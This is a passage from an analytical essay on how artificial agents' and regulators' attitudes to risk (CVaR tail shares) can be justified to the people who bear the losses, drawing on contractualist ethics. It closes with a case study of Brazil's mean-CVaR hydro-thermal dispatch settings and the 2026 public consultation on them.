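A regulator could avoid these difficulties by setting one level for every agent of a given kind. Thoma notes in favour of this that manufacturers and regulators determine the outcome of many choices at once. To build cautious cars for cautious owners, they would have to ignore the extra deaths they expect across the fleet. The drawback is that companies or governments would take control of decisions that individuals used to make, and would sometimes impose choices that the individuals would reject even after careful thought.

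The regulator still has to choose the level. Thoma's survey mentions a proposal by Tobey Scharding that a public risk is justifiable if it is acceptable to someone with the average attitude in the population. For CVaR, the average is ambiguous, so a regulator following this proposal would have to say which average it meant. Suppose half the population has a tail share of 10% and the other half is risk-neutral, with a tail share of 100%. At the average tail share of 55%, the earlier option B, a 5% chance of losing 100, is better than option A, a certain loss of 10. But if the regulator averages the two groups' evaluations instead, B counts as a loss of 27.5 and A as a loss of 10, so A is better.

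A uniform level also doesn't have to mean risk neutrality. Applying CVaR to the fleet's total gives almost the same choices as the plain average if agents fail independently, but it can require more caution than most users would ask for if agents share faults. A regulator that can estimate shared faults therefore has a good reason to set one level for the whole fleet when the risks fall mainly on people other than the user. The case for individual settings is stronger when users bear most of the risk themselves. Whether the people at risk could accept the result depends on fairness between them as well as on the total.

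### The strain on shared responsibility

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Thoma argues that this view is harder to maintain when designers' and users' viewpoints support different designs. If cars follow their owners' caution, more people will almost certainly die across the fleet, and it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for the total number of deaths. If rescue centres are risk-neutral, some will save nobody when they could have saved one person for certain. Blaming a local authority for a choice it would never have made also seems unfair.

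Thoma thinks negotiation does not solve the problem, because the parties would first have to agree on whether they were negotiating about one choice or many. This may be too pessimistic. A manufacturer and a group of owners could compare the consequences of a cautious fleet and a risk-neutral one, both for single trips and for all trips together. They could then settle on something in between, though they would still need to decide who is responsible for the compromise.

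Clatterbuck and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing responsibility, which they connect to supervision. A driver who has agreed to watch the road and take over may be accountable for a crash, while the company is at least partly accountable if it does the monitoring itself. They also want developers to tell users in advance what they will take responsibility for. But a driver can supervise a car well without having had any say in how cautious it is. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, raises a similar worry that digital stand-ins may have to act without knowing what the people they represent would choose, even though those people are responsible for the result.

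## Justifying the choice to the people who bear the losses

After deciding whose attitude to risk a reservoir controller should reflect, the utility must still justify the choice to households below the dam, with reasons that someone in their position could accept. These households did not choose the tail share and may get none of their water from the reservoir, but they could lose their homes.

In an invented example, a utility serves 100 people and must pass on a loss in one of three ways. A levy costs each person 1 for certain. A sacrifice costs one named person 80 and everyone else nothing. A lottery also costs one person 80, but picks that person at random.

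The total loss is 100 under the levy and 80 under the sacrifice or the lottery. Each total is certain, so it equals the CVaR at every tail share. A designer who minimises the CVaR of the total therefore rejects the levy and is indifferent between the sacrifice and the lottery.

The 100 people would see the choice differently. In the lottery, each has a 1% chance of losing 80. At a tail share of 5%, the CVaR of each person's own loss is 0.01 × 80/0.05 = 16, compared with 1 under the levy. All 100 would reject the lottery at that tail share, even if the designer used the same one. Adding up the losses hides the risk to each person, because the total is always 80. Only people with a tail share above 80% would prefer the lottery to the levy.

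The sacrifice and the lottery also differ in fairness. Thoma describes the same problem with expected utility theory. If one of two people must suffer a harm, the theory cannot distinguish between picking one of them and tossing a coin, although the coin seems fairer.

### A tail of events and a tail of people

The tail in CVaR is a share of events, but a designer can also average over a share of people. If person i loses ℓᵢ, the average loss of the worst-off share β of n people is

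W(ℓ) = min over t of { t + Σ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0)/(βn) }

This is the minimisation formula for CVaR with people in place of episodes. The designer can combine it with chance in two ways. One is to calculate W in each episode and average the results, which measures how badly the worst-off people fare, whoever they turn out to be. The other is to average each person's loss over all episodes and then calculate W, which measures how bad the worst prospects are. Philosophers call these the ex post and ex ante views.

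| Measure | Levy | Sacrifice | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total loss, any tail share | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Worst-off 5% of people, ex post | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Worst-off 5% of people, ex ante | 1 | 16 | 0.8 |

The levy does better on the ex post measure, and the lottery does better on the ex ante measure. Only the ex ante measure distinguishes the lottery from the sacrifice. It also distinguishes between the two earlier policies, which each flood ten houses in one year out of twenty. Suppose there are 100 houses, and one policy always floods the same ten while the other floods ten at random. The worst-off tenth of households face a 5% chance of a flood each year under the first policy and 0.5% under the second.

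Either measure requires a simulator that records each household's losses separately. The designer must also choose β, which raises the same kind of question as choosing the tail share.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

One traditional test of fairness is what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will turn out to be. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise expected utility, and would therefore choose the highest average well-being. If the loss measures well-being correctly, this implies a tail share of 100%. The loss should already include any extra concern about severe harm, so if a loss of 80 is more than 80 times as bad as a loss of 1, the designer should give it a higher number.

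Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this kind of addition ignores that gains and losses fall on different people. In Hansson's example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a manager who minimises expected deaths would send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do that because it would be unfair to the repairman.

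Making the designer more cautious does not help the repairman. At a tail share of 5%, the CVaR is one death if he goes in and about 17 if the manager releases the gas, assuming the neighbours' deaths are independent. No tail share reverses this ranking, but the ex ante measure does if it averages over fewer than 900 of the 10,001 people involved.

A defender of averaging can reply that the ten neighbours who would probably die are individuals too, and that a society that always minimises expected deaths will be safer for almost everyone. Hansson accepts part of this for frequent, independent events. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year. The argument is weaker for unique or very rare events, because there are too few of them for the outcomes to average out. It also requires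 the burden to fall on different people over time. If the same street floods every time, its residents gain nothing from the total evening out.

John Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but concluded that people behind it would give priority to the worst-off position in society. In the example, this priority favours the levy, because nobody loses more than 1 under it. It implies a very small share of people, β, but not necessarily a small tail share of events. The tail share falls to zero as well only if the designer also looks for the worst position across every possible outcome.

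The main objection is that the rule can require almost any sacrifice from everyone else. It would impose a levy of 79 on each of 100 people, 7,900 in total, to spare one person a loss of 80. Harsanyi made a similar objection about probability. He argued that someone who looked only at the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way there.

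Defenders reply that Rawls was discussing the basic institutions of a society, not single decisions, and that the worst-off position can be that of a group. Averaging over a group does make the rule milder, and β determines by how much. If β is 5%, the ex post measure favours a levy of up to 16 each to prevent one person from losing 80. At 10% the limit is 8, and at 100% it is 0.80.

Hansson points out that, in both versions of the veil, the people behind it need not all follow the same rule for dealing with risk. If they agree because they happen to share a rule, their agreement comes from that rule and the veil has added little. In the example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people chooses the levy if their tail share is below 80%, and one of the alternatives if it is higher. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but the designer still needs another way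 to choose a tail share.

### Objections that one person can raise

Contractualism, a theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, compares people's objections one at a time. An action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf and cannot add their objections together, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one death. The named victim would lose 80 in the sacrifice, so their objection to it outweighs anyone's objection to the levy.

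Whether the lottery is acceptable depends on when people raise their objections. Beforehand (ex ante), each person faces an average loss of 0.8, which gives them a weaker objection than a certain loss of 1 would. Afterwards (ex post), somebody has lost 80 and has a stronger objection than anyone who would have lost 1. Scanlon took the ex post view in his 1998 book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, including Scanlon, now favour the ex ante view or a combination of the two.

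Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out an example that the philosopher Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless a planner chooses one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
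- Vaccine 3 restores 999,000 children to full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 known children.

The ex post view selects Vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2. Frick prefers Vaccine 2. To see why, consider one child, Ann, and rate full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 gives Ann an expected value of 9.99, so a planner who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true of every other child, so the planner can tell each family afterwards that the choice was in their child's interest.

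This argument also works for fairly cautious parents. At a tail share of 5%, Vaccine 2 has a CVaR of 0.2 for each child and Vaccine 1 has a CVaR of 2. A parent would prefer Vaccine 1 only at a tail share below 0.5%.

If Vaccine 1 were not available, a planner who minimises the CVaR of total deaths would choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 causes exactly 1,000 deaths. Vaccine 2 also causes 1,000 on average, but the number varies, and the average number of deaths in the worst 5% of outcomes is about 1,065. Vaccine 3 has the lower CVaR at every tail share below 100%. The planner would let 1,000 known children die to be certain of the total, and could not tell their families that this was in the children's interest. This is a stronger objection to CVaR of the total than the objection that it ranks the lottery and the sacrifice equally.

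Rüger rejects Frick's view because it makes too much depend on ignorance. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those 25 boxes have thicker glass, so the hostages in them would survive but be disfigured, which reduces the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage expects to lose 0.38 from the single shot and 0.48 from the 25 shots, so the ex ante view lets the villain kill Zeta. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

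Cautious hostages could avoid this result. At a tail share of 5%, the single shot has a CVaR of 7.7 for each hostage, and the 25 shots have a CVaR of 0.5. But in a group of more than 400, even cautious hostages would accept the single shot, so Rüger's objection would apply again.

The objection matters to a designer because it can be convenient not to know who will bear the losses. A utility that never surveys which cellars lie lowest can describe a burden on particular households as a risk shared by the whole valley. Frick allows a planner to act without knowing who the victims will be if finding out would be very expensive, but a survey of cellars would not be.

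The ex post view has a different problem in that it seems to prohibit too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris, so some injuries are almost certain. Nobody would lose as much by giving up flying as the injured lose, so the view seems to prohibit flying. Endörfer replies that the view prohibits less than its critics think. It ignores harms that will probably never happen to anyone. When the harms on both sides are comparable, the number of people harmed can also decide which is permitted, so ambulances may speed if this saves more lives than it takes. Compensation can make other activities acceptable.

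Some cases seem to call for both views, such as a pair from the philosopher Frances Kamm cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would not forbid the drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see. Frick responds by requiring every step of a plan to be justifiable when someone carries it out. A controller could then follow a rule under which the weather determines which street floods, but could not draw lots between two streets and deliberately flood the one chosen, because the victims would be known by then. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen instead compares people's objections by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

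A personal tail share can also express a position between the two views. In a case introduced by Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people are working in a field that contains a mine. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z refuses, the mine will injure one worker, and the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If the pneumonia counts as a loss of 1, each worker's average loss is 0.1, so on the ex ante view Z may refuse, which most people find hard to accept.

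If the workers' objections are measured by their CVaR, the result depends on the tail share. At 100%, each objection is 0.1, as on the ex ante view. At 10% it equals Z's, at 5% it is 2, and at 1% or less it is 10, as on the ex post view. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when each of n people has about a 1/n chance of suffering it, so the ex post view corresponds to a personal tail share of about 1/n. For the people under the flight paths, that share is one in ten million, far below the 5% common in technical papers.

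This tail share would apply to each person's own losses, not to the total. Contractualists would probably also want the same share for everyone in a similar position, since Scanlon's theory relies on what people in a position generally have reason to want. The theory does not determine a number, because contractualists disagree about how far to move from one view to the other.

### Consent and compensation

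The simplest justification would be that the people at risk had agreed to the choice. Hansson points out that requiring everyone's actual consent would let each person veto their neighbours' driving and heating, leading to a stalemate. Around a reservoir, the households could block a high water level and the farms could block a low one.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* proposes a weaker requirement. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but an equitable system of risk-taking can override it if the system works to that person's advantage. Each household must therefore be better off under the whole arrangement, including the tail share, than it would be without the arrangement. This does not determine what the tail share should be. A household that gets flood protection and cheap water from the dam may well be better off. One that gets only the risk is like Jeb, an Amish farmer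 in the literature who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with aeroplanes. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from a society in which people are free to live as they choose, but this is a weak answer for a household whose risk comes from one identifiable dam.

Compensation might make the choice easier to justify to the people who bear the losses. Endörfer compares two schemes for the people under the flight paths. One pays each injured person $500,000, which is assumed to make up fully for the injury. The other pays everyone $0.50 in advance and gives the victims nothing more. Both are worth $0.50 per person on average, so someone who takes the ex ante view, and looks only at average prospects, has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell an injured farmer that the 50 cents had settled the matter, and concludes that the ex ante view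 cannot explain what people owe to victims.

Even risk-averse people may not insist on the larger payment. Under CVaR, someone with a tail share of 5% would give up the right to $500,000 if injured for anything over $10 in advance. Everyone would accept such advance payments, which would cost about $100 million, compared with an expected $5 million for paying the victims, yet the injured would still be left with about $10 each. People would hold out for the full $500,000 only at a tail share of one in a million or less. A designer who wants to protect victims should therefore promise to compensate them after the event rather than rely on a cautious tail share.

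In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm argues that even full compensation may not be enough. People don't consent to a loss just because a payment would leave them as well off as before, and inferring their consent takes away their chance to decide. Replacing a stolen bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft. If payment were always enough, a bully could justify hurting someone repeatedly by paying each time. Hayenhjelm argues that compensation can repair a wrong if it also expresses regret and apology, which a standing payment from a flood fund might not do.

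Endörfer counts death among the harms that money cannot put right, and accepts that the ex post view may prohibit an activity that risks such harms, unless stopping it would cause comparable harm. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk even a reparable kind of harm if there would be more of it than anyone could realistically repair. The designer therefore has a reason to consider total losses, because one large flood can destroy more homes than a utility can pay for.

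Compensation also requires identifying the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them get leukaemia, ten of whom would have got it anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. A reservoir controller can cause a similar problem by making a flood deeper. A household that loses its kitchen may be unable to prove that another policy would have saved it.

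### The complaint against caution

Caution often imposes losses on people other than those it protects. In another invented example, a reservoir serves 1,000 farms and lies above 50 houses. Keeping the water low means each farm loses 1 a year from reduced irrigation. Keeping it high creates a 2% chance each year of a flood that causes a loss of 300 at every house.

| | Water kept low | Water kept high |
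|---|---|---|
| Average total loss | 1,000 | 300 |
| CVaR of the total, tail share 5% | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Average loss per farm | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss per house | 0 | 6 |

A designer with a tail share of 5% keeps the water low. The farmers could object that they lose 1,000 every year to save the householders an average of 300. Lowering the tail share gives the flood more weight but doesn't change the farmers' loss, so the designer decides against the farmers at any tail share below 30%.

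On either contractualist view, the farmers' objection fails because each farmer loses 1, while each household faces an average loss of 6, or an actual loss of 300 in a flood. The farmers can reply that this way of comparing objections would give the same answer even if there were a million farms. With enough farms, that answer seems unreasonable, which is a reason to keep some weight on the average total as well as on the worst-off people.

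A useful check is to ask whether the people protected would pay for the protection. Each household would have to pay 20 a year to make up for the farms' losses. A household with a tail share of 5% would agree, because its own CVaR from the high water level is 120. If most households refused, that would suggest the designer was being more cautious than they wanted. But this test has a serious flaw. Poor households might refuse only because they can't afford to pay, and people may reasonably feel that they shouldn't have to pay their neighbours not to flood them.

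Compensation is another solution if the flood damages only property. The utility keeps the water high, and the farms pay into a fund that compensates the households for their losses. This costs each farm an average of 0.3 a year instead of 1. But the fund must have 15,000 available when a flood comes. If it held only 6,000, the CVaR at a tail share of 5%, it could pay just 40% of the damage, because three-fifths of that tail is years without a flood. If floods kill people, compensation doesn't solve the problem, and the case for keeping the water low becomes much stronger.

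Cautious designs can also move risk from one group to another. A controller that releases water early to protect a city might flood a village downstream more often. Brazil has had a public dispute about who pays for caution in its electricity system.

### What a designer could say to each group

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. One person can have all three roles, but pedestrians near a driverless taxi are only exposed to the risk, and they may have no say in the decisions they depend on. The designer therefore needs to justify the choice to each group separately.

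A designer could tell the households below the dam their own chance of a flood under the chosen policy and under the main alternatives, and explain that no street faces a much larger risk than another without a good reason. Residents of a street that does face more risk need to know what the utility will do for them before a flood and what it will pay afterwards. Households couldn't learn any of this from the CVaR of the valley's total loss.

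The designer could explain to the farms how much each of them loses from the low water level, how much harm that level prevents, and why the households could not reasonably bear that harm instead. If the farms get no protection in return, the designer should also be able to explain why the households or the public are not sharing the loss. People who get no benefit from the reservoir have the strongest claim to compensation, or to a policy that avoids the risk.

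Telling people about the risk is part of the justification, even if secrecy would reduce the total harm. In a case from the contractualist literature, city officials have to remove hazardous waste. If they warn the public, some curious people will climb the barriers and injure their lungs. If they work in secret, fewer people will be injured, but the victims will have had no chance to stay indoors. A designer who minimised the CVaR of total injuries would choose secrecy. Contractualists hold that the officials must warn the public, because people have good reason to want control over the risks they face.

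Some common reasons for choosing a tail share would not satisfy any of these groups. Training may be faster with a tail share of 20%, but a flooded household has no reason to care about that unless the extra computing would have caused people a comparable loss. Custom would not satisfy them either. Hansson notes that the most common proposals for a limit of concern about lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, but treats these as levels that people accept, which need not be acceptable. The people below the dam never accepted a tail share of 5%, so it lacks even that support.

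The designer's own liability is the worst of the three reasons. Capping the recorded loss at the utility's legal liability, as in the earlier spillway example, leaves out any loss above that amount, which the households still bear.

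## Two public choices of a tail measure: Brazil's electricity dispatch and bank capital rules

Brazil's electricity authorities have to justify their choice of tail share to the public. They use computer models to plan how much water the dams release and how much fuel the thermal power plants burn. The models minimise a mean-CVaR objective, and the government publishes the objective's settings, opens them to comment and reviews them once a year. Bank regulators also chose a tail measure in public when they replaced VaR with expected shortfall. In both cases, officials set the number largely by matching the caution of their existing arrangement.

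### Spending water or burning fuel

Releasing water from a dam today saves fuel, but if the rains then fail, the country has to run its most expensive plants or cut off customers. Holding the water back means burning more fuel now, and the water goes to waste if the reservoirs later overflow.

Three models handle this trade-off. NEWAVE plans furthest ahead, DECOMP plans the shorter term in more detail, and DESSEM works in half-hour steps. Their results also set the short-term price of electricity. The objective weights the average cost by 1−λ and the CVaR of the cost by λ, according to *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), a calibration study by CT PMO/PLD, a technical committee that the grid operator and the electricity trading chamber coordinate.

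The cost includes fuel and a penalty for unmet demand. Until 2013 the models minimised only the average cost, which could leave the reservoirs very low after a run of dry years.

NEWAVE uses stochastic dual dynamic programming. It first simulates many sequences of river flows under its current plan and records how full the reservoirs would be each month. It then works backwards from the last month. For each recorded level, it finds the cheapest way to meet demand under a range of possible flows and combines the costs, giving extra weight to the worst α of them. Each combination gives a straight-line estimate of how future costs fall as storage rises. After many passes, these lines together give the value of stored water, and the models run a thermal plant when its fuel costs less than the value of the water it saves.

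The method is related to reinforcement learning, since both improve a policy through simulation and estimate the future cost of being in a given situation. But NEWAVE solves an explicit model of the reservoirs and power plants, using river-flow probabilities that engineers supply, rather than learning by trial and error. Brazil's experience is therefore more useful for understanding how to choose and govern the settings of a mean-CVaR objective than for predicting how a trained neural network would behave under one.

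The algorithm applies the extra weight at every backward step, which makes the risk measure nested, even though the published formula looks like a static CVaR of the total cost.

### Five pairs since 2013

Brazilian documents write the settings as a pair (α, λ) in per cent. The slides for the meeting that settled the 2027 values (CT PMO/PLD, 2026) list every pair so far and the model changes made alongside them. The two weight columns below follow from the earlier formula for the mean-CVaR objective.

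| In force from | Pair (α, λ) | Weight of a tail case relative to any other | Share of all weight on the worst 15% | Model changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | (50,25) | 1.7 | 19% | first use of CVaR |
| May 2017 | (50,40) | 2.3 | 21% | simpler pricing of unmet demand |
| January 2020 | (50,35) | 2.1 | 20% | minimum storage levels |
| January 2023 | (25,35) | 3.2 | 31% | new statistical model of river flows |
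| January 2025 | (15,40) | 5.4 | 49% | individual representation of hydropower plants |

At (15,40), each case in the tail counts 0.6 + 0.4/0.15 = 3.27 times its probability, and every other case counts 0.6 times its probability. The worst 15% of scenarios therefore have a total weight of 49%, made up of the 40% placed on the tail and another 9% from their share of the average (15% of the remaining 60%). Two trade-press articles, *Debate on risk aversion in the electricity sector gains political pressure* (Freire, 2026) and *CMSE decides today the future of CVaR and mobilizes the electricity sector* (Sil, 2026), report the weight as 40%, which leaves out the 9%. The pair most critics wanted, (15,30), would give the worst 15% a weight of about 40%.

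Even the 49% figure applies to only one step. Because the measure is nested, a scenario that falls in the tail at two successive steps counts about 30 times as much as an equally probable one that stays outside the tail at both.

The last pair, which looks far more cautious than its predecessor, took effect on the same day as a change of model. The older version of NEWAVE pools the reservoirs into about a dozen large ones, while the "hybrid" version in use since 2025 represents hydropower plants individually. The government's Electricity Sector Monitoring Committee (CMSE), which fixes the pair, regards (15,40) in the hybrid version as equivalent to (25,35) in the older one. Freire reports that market analysts disagree and think the two changes together made the models much more conservative.

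The technical committee's simulations support the official view, but they cover only dry years. In one scenario for 2026, the hybrid version with (15,40) used an average of 103 megawatts (MW) less thermal power than the older version with (25,35). With (15,30) it used 356 MW less, and with (15,50) it used 529 MW more. Averaged over all four scenarios, (15,40) was again the closest match. The comparison shows that the level of caution stayed roughly constant in 2025, but it doesn't test whether (25,35) was the right level to preserve.

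### A second attitude to risk in the override

The CMSE can also order thermal plants to run that the models would leave off as too expensive. Brazilian engineers call this generation "out of merit order", and it is the main way people override the models.

To decide when to intervene, the committee consults a storage curve that the grid operator draws up each year. The curve has three lines, each showing how full the reservoirs must be in a given month to get through the dry season safely with a certain amount of thermal generation. For 2026, the green line is based on average thermal generation of about 10,100 MW, the yellow line on 14,700 MW, and the red line on running every thermal plant in the country, about 19,600 MW. If storage is halfway between the green and yellow lines, the curve calls for roughly 12,400 MW.

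To draw the curve, the grid operator generates 2,000 artificial river-flow scenarios, ranks them by the dry-season flow of the Paraná river and bases the lines on a scenario that corresponds to the worst 1%. The overseer's test therefore uses a much smaller tail than the 15% in the models.

This difference explains why a less cautious model leads to more intervention. With a lower λ, the models assign a lower value to stored water and schedule less thermal generation. The reservoirs fall, the curve requires more thermal generation than the models have scheduled, and the committee orders the rest. In simulations that started with low reservoirs, CT PMO/PLD found that less risk aversion led to more out-of-merit generation and a larger system charge to cover it. Lowering λ therefore reduces the system's caution less than it seems to, because the override restores some of it.

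In the earlier reservoir example, an engineer overrode the controller after a storm because the two evaluated the same CVaR at different times. Brazil's models and its committee differ in the measure itself, so the authorities adjust the models to schedule most of what the committee would otherwise order. This makes overrides rarer and prices more informative, but it also makes the number of overrides a poor test of the objective. A low number means that the models and the committee agree, but both could be too cautious or not cautious enough.

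### Calibrating the models to the storage curve

The technical committee measures this agreement with a single figure. For each of several scenarios, it simulates a year, adds up the thermal generation that the models schedule on economic grounds, and divides it by the total that the storage curve requires. A result of 100% means the models alone would schedule as much thermal generation as the curve requires. The committee then averages the results.

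The 2026 study tested five pairs, from (15,30) to (15,50), in four scenarios. The scenarios combined river flows at 60% or 80% of their long-term average with reservoirs that started as low as in January 2021 or as full as in January 2025. The pair (15,35) was the first to reach the 100% target, and (15,40) scored about 106%.

On that result alone, (15,35) would have been enough. But in December 2025, almost three months before the public consultation opened, the CMSE had instructed the technical committee to preserve the existing perception of risk. The study therefore tested pairs on either side of (15,40) and also judged them by how close they came to current practice, a criterion that (15,40) was almost certain to meet.

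The figure can also hide a shortfall in the scenarios where the reservoirs are low, which weakens it as a measure of safety. In the two scenarios with fuller reservoirs, storage never fell below the curve. In that case the method sets the requirement equal to whatever the models generate, up to the level of the green line, so the score cannot fall below 100%, and surplus generation raises the average.

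In June, the technical committee reran the simulations to include about 20 gigawatts (GW) of reserve capacity contracted at auctions in March. At the current setting, the score fell by 17.9 points in one scenario, 21.5 in another and 1.4 in a third, and did not change in the fourth. The average drop of 10.2 points takes the score from about 106% to about 96%. But in the scenario with the 17.9-point drop, storage stayed above the curve throughout, and the new plants only reduced surplus thermal generation. The score can therefore fall either because the country is less well protected or because it has stopped burning fuel it does not need. A regulator would do better to report the shortfall in the dry, low-reservoir scenarios separately.

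### Different pairs, similar behaviour

Some respondents objected that the study varied only λ and kept α at 15%. An annex gives the technical committee's reason. The committee ran the models with α at 15%, 20% and 25%, each combined with five values of λ, and found that every α had at least one λ that produced nearly the same costs, thermal generation and storage as the others. In a simulated dry July, for example, the (α, λ) pairs (25,45), (20,40) and (15,40) all had thermal costs close to those of the current setting.

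The values in these pairs look quite different. At a single step, the pairs put 35%, 39% and 49% of the weight on the worst 15% of cases. α alone is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the system is, and debating whether the tail share should be 15% or 25% would be of little use without also settling λ. People outside the technical committee can judge a pair more easily by its consequences, such as how much fuel the system burns in an ordinary year and how full the reservoirs are after a drought.

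The equivalence also may not hold in conditions worse than those the committee simulated, because the three pairs give a one-in-a-hundred drought different weights, between 2.35 and 3.27 times its probability at each step.

Small changes in λ sometimes have a large effect. When the technical committee tested the half-hourly model on real data for 15 January 2026, the pairs (15,40) and (15,50) led to about 3,000 to 5,000 MW more thermal generation than the other pairs. On 10 January, even (15,50) added only 500 to 1,000 MW for much of the day. For comparison, average national demand in May was about 79,600 MW.

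### The 2026 consultation

The technical committee invited comments from 24 February to 10 April 2026 and received 45 valid replies. Most wanted less caution.

| Preferred pair | Replies | Share of weight on the worst 15% |
|---|---|---|
| (15,25) | 1 | 36.3% |
| (15,30) | 29 | 40.5% |
| (15,35) | 4 | 44.8% |
| (15,40), the existing pair | 11 | 49.0% |

Supporters of (15,30) and (15,35) both appealed to the 100% target. The first group preferred (15,30) because its score came closest to 100%, while the second treated 100% as a minimum, which (15,35) was the first pair to reach. Supporters of (15,30) also pointed to falling demand and growing capacity, which left the country with a larger margin of safety. One reply in favour of (15,35) estimated that inflation in 2025 would have been 4.15% under either pair, instead of 4.26%, so choosing (15,30) over (15,35) would not have lowered inflation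 further.

Those who wanted to keep (15,40) said that the simulations were known to be optimistic, that recent rainfall gave reason for caution, and that international tensions could disrupt fuel supplies. They also argued that investors need stable rules, and that the authorities should change the level of risk aversion only for structural reasons.

The sharpest technical criticism came from the trading company Comerc, which, according to Sil, argued that NEWAVE's calculations do not converge properly, that the extreme scenarios do little to distinguish one pair from another, and that the authorities have no objective numerical rule for choosing a pair. The last point is hard to answer, because the official method ends by picking a pair based on the CMSE's guidance on whether to raise, lower or maintain the level of caution. The committee could have explained what would have persuaded it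 to choose differently, even though a formula could not have removed that judgement.

Another objection was that the models count caution several times, through CVaR, the penalty for unmet demand and the minimum storage levels. The technical committee replied that CVaR is an economic instrument and minimum storage a physical one. This does not fully answer the objection. NEWAVE enforces the minimum levels by adding a penalty to the cost, equal to the running cost of the most expensive thermal plant, and CVaR then gives extra weight to scenarios where that penalty applies. Together, the measures could be too cautious even if each has a good purpose.

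The technical committee had better evidence on price volatility, which critics blamed for a loss of trading in the electricity market. In its simulations, greater risk aversion did not come with larger month-to-month price swings. It attributed part of the variation to the models' more detailed treatment of time and to the growth of other kinds of generation. It also denied that risk aversion directly causes wind and solar plants to be shut down when the grid cannot take their power, although it found in its own study that dams tended to spill more water under the more cautious pairs.

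### What caution costs and who pays

Seven industry associations campaigned for a lower setting. Freire reports their estimate that the extra thermal generation could cost up to R$5.4 billion (5.4 billion reais), depending on the pair, for about 2% more water in the reservoirs. Sil, writing a month later, cites a different estimate from the associations' manifesto of about R$3 billion for 0.4 percentage points of storage under (15,40). These work out at R$2.7 billion and R$7.5 billion for each extra point, so the estimated cost of storing more water depends heavily on the assumptions.

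Both figures also leave out some of the benefits of the spending. Unless the reservoirs overflow, the saved water will replace fuel later, and in a drought it replaces the most expensive fuel or prevents power cuts. A small average gain in storage could be a large gain in the few years when it matters, which is the reason for using CVaR. To judge the trade-off, the public would need to know the cost in ordinary years and the storage and shortages in the worst years.

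CT PMO/PLD estimated the effect on regulated electricity bills in each of its four scenarios. The gap between the costs of the most and least cautious pairs was R$4.6 billion in the worst scenario, with very low flows and low reservoirs, and R$6.0 billion in the mildest. In the two intermediate scenarios it was R$11.3 billion and R$16.8 billion. In the worst scenario, a less cautious pair saved money on some items but raised the system charge and the cost of thermal contracts, so the effects partly cancelled out. CT PMO/PLD cautions against relying on the absolute amounts because it simplified the distribution companies and the timing of tariff changes.

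The associations also called the existing setting "a transfer of income from consumers" to generators. This can happen because a more cautious model puts a higher value on water, which raises the short-term price and benefits any company that still has electricity to sell. Arnaldo Jardim, a member of Congress, wrote to the head of the grid operator in April that large generators were holding back power to sell at these prices while industry and traders struggled to find contracts.

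Brazil's large hydropower plants can lose from greater caution, however. They share their output through a common pool, and when the pool produces less than its members have sold, they have to buy the difference at the short-term price. More cautious dispatch reduces hydropower generation and raises that price, so the plants have to buy more electricity and pay more for each unit. The technical committee found that if the plants had sold all their guaranteed output in advance, their losses grew as the models became more cautious. Consumers on regulated tariffs bear part of those losses, because some hydropower contracts pass the risk on to them.

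The campaigners also had interests of their own. Sil's list of the seven signatories includes associations of wind generators and electricity traders as well as consumer groups. Supporters of (15,30) told the consultation that it would narrow the price gap between regions and so reduce the losses of generators in the Northeast. They expected consumers to benefit later.

Lowering λ would also shift costs between the market price and a charge shared among consumers. A thermal plant's cost affects the market price when the models schedule the plant, but much of it goes into the shared charge when the CMSE orders the plant to run. As with the households below the dam, a total for everyone does not show what each household would pay.

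Miguel (2025), an earlier critic, estimated the extra cost to consumers in the free market at about R$18 billion. The estimate compares prices of electricity for delivery the following year, which rose from R$169 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to R$237 in 2025, although the reservoirs were about 70% full both times. Miguel attributes the whole increase to excessive risk aversion. But the hybrid model was introduced at the same time as the new pair, and expectations about rain and demand may also have changed, so comparing the two years cannot isolate the pair's effect.

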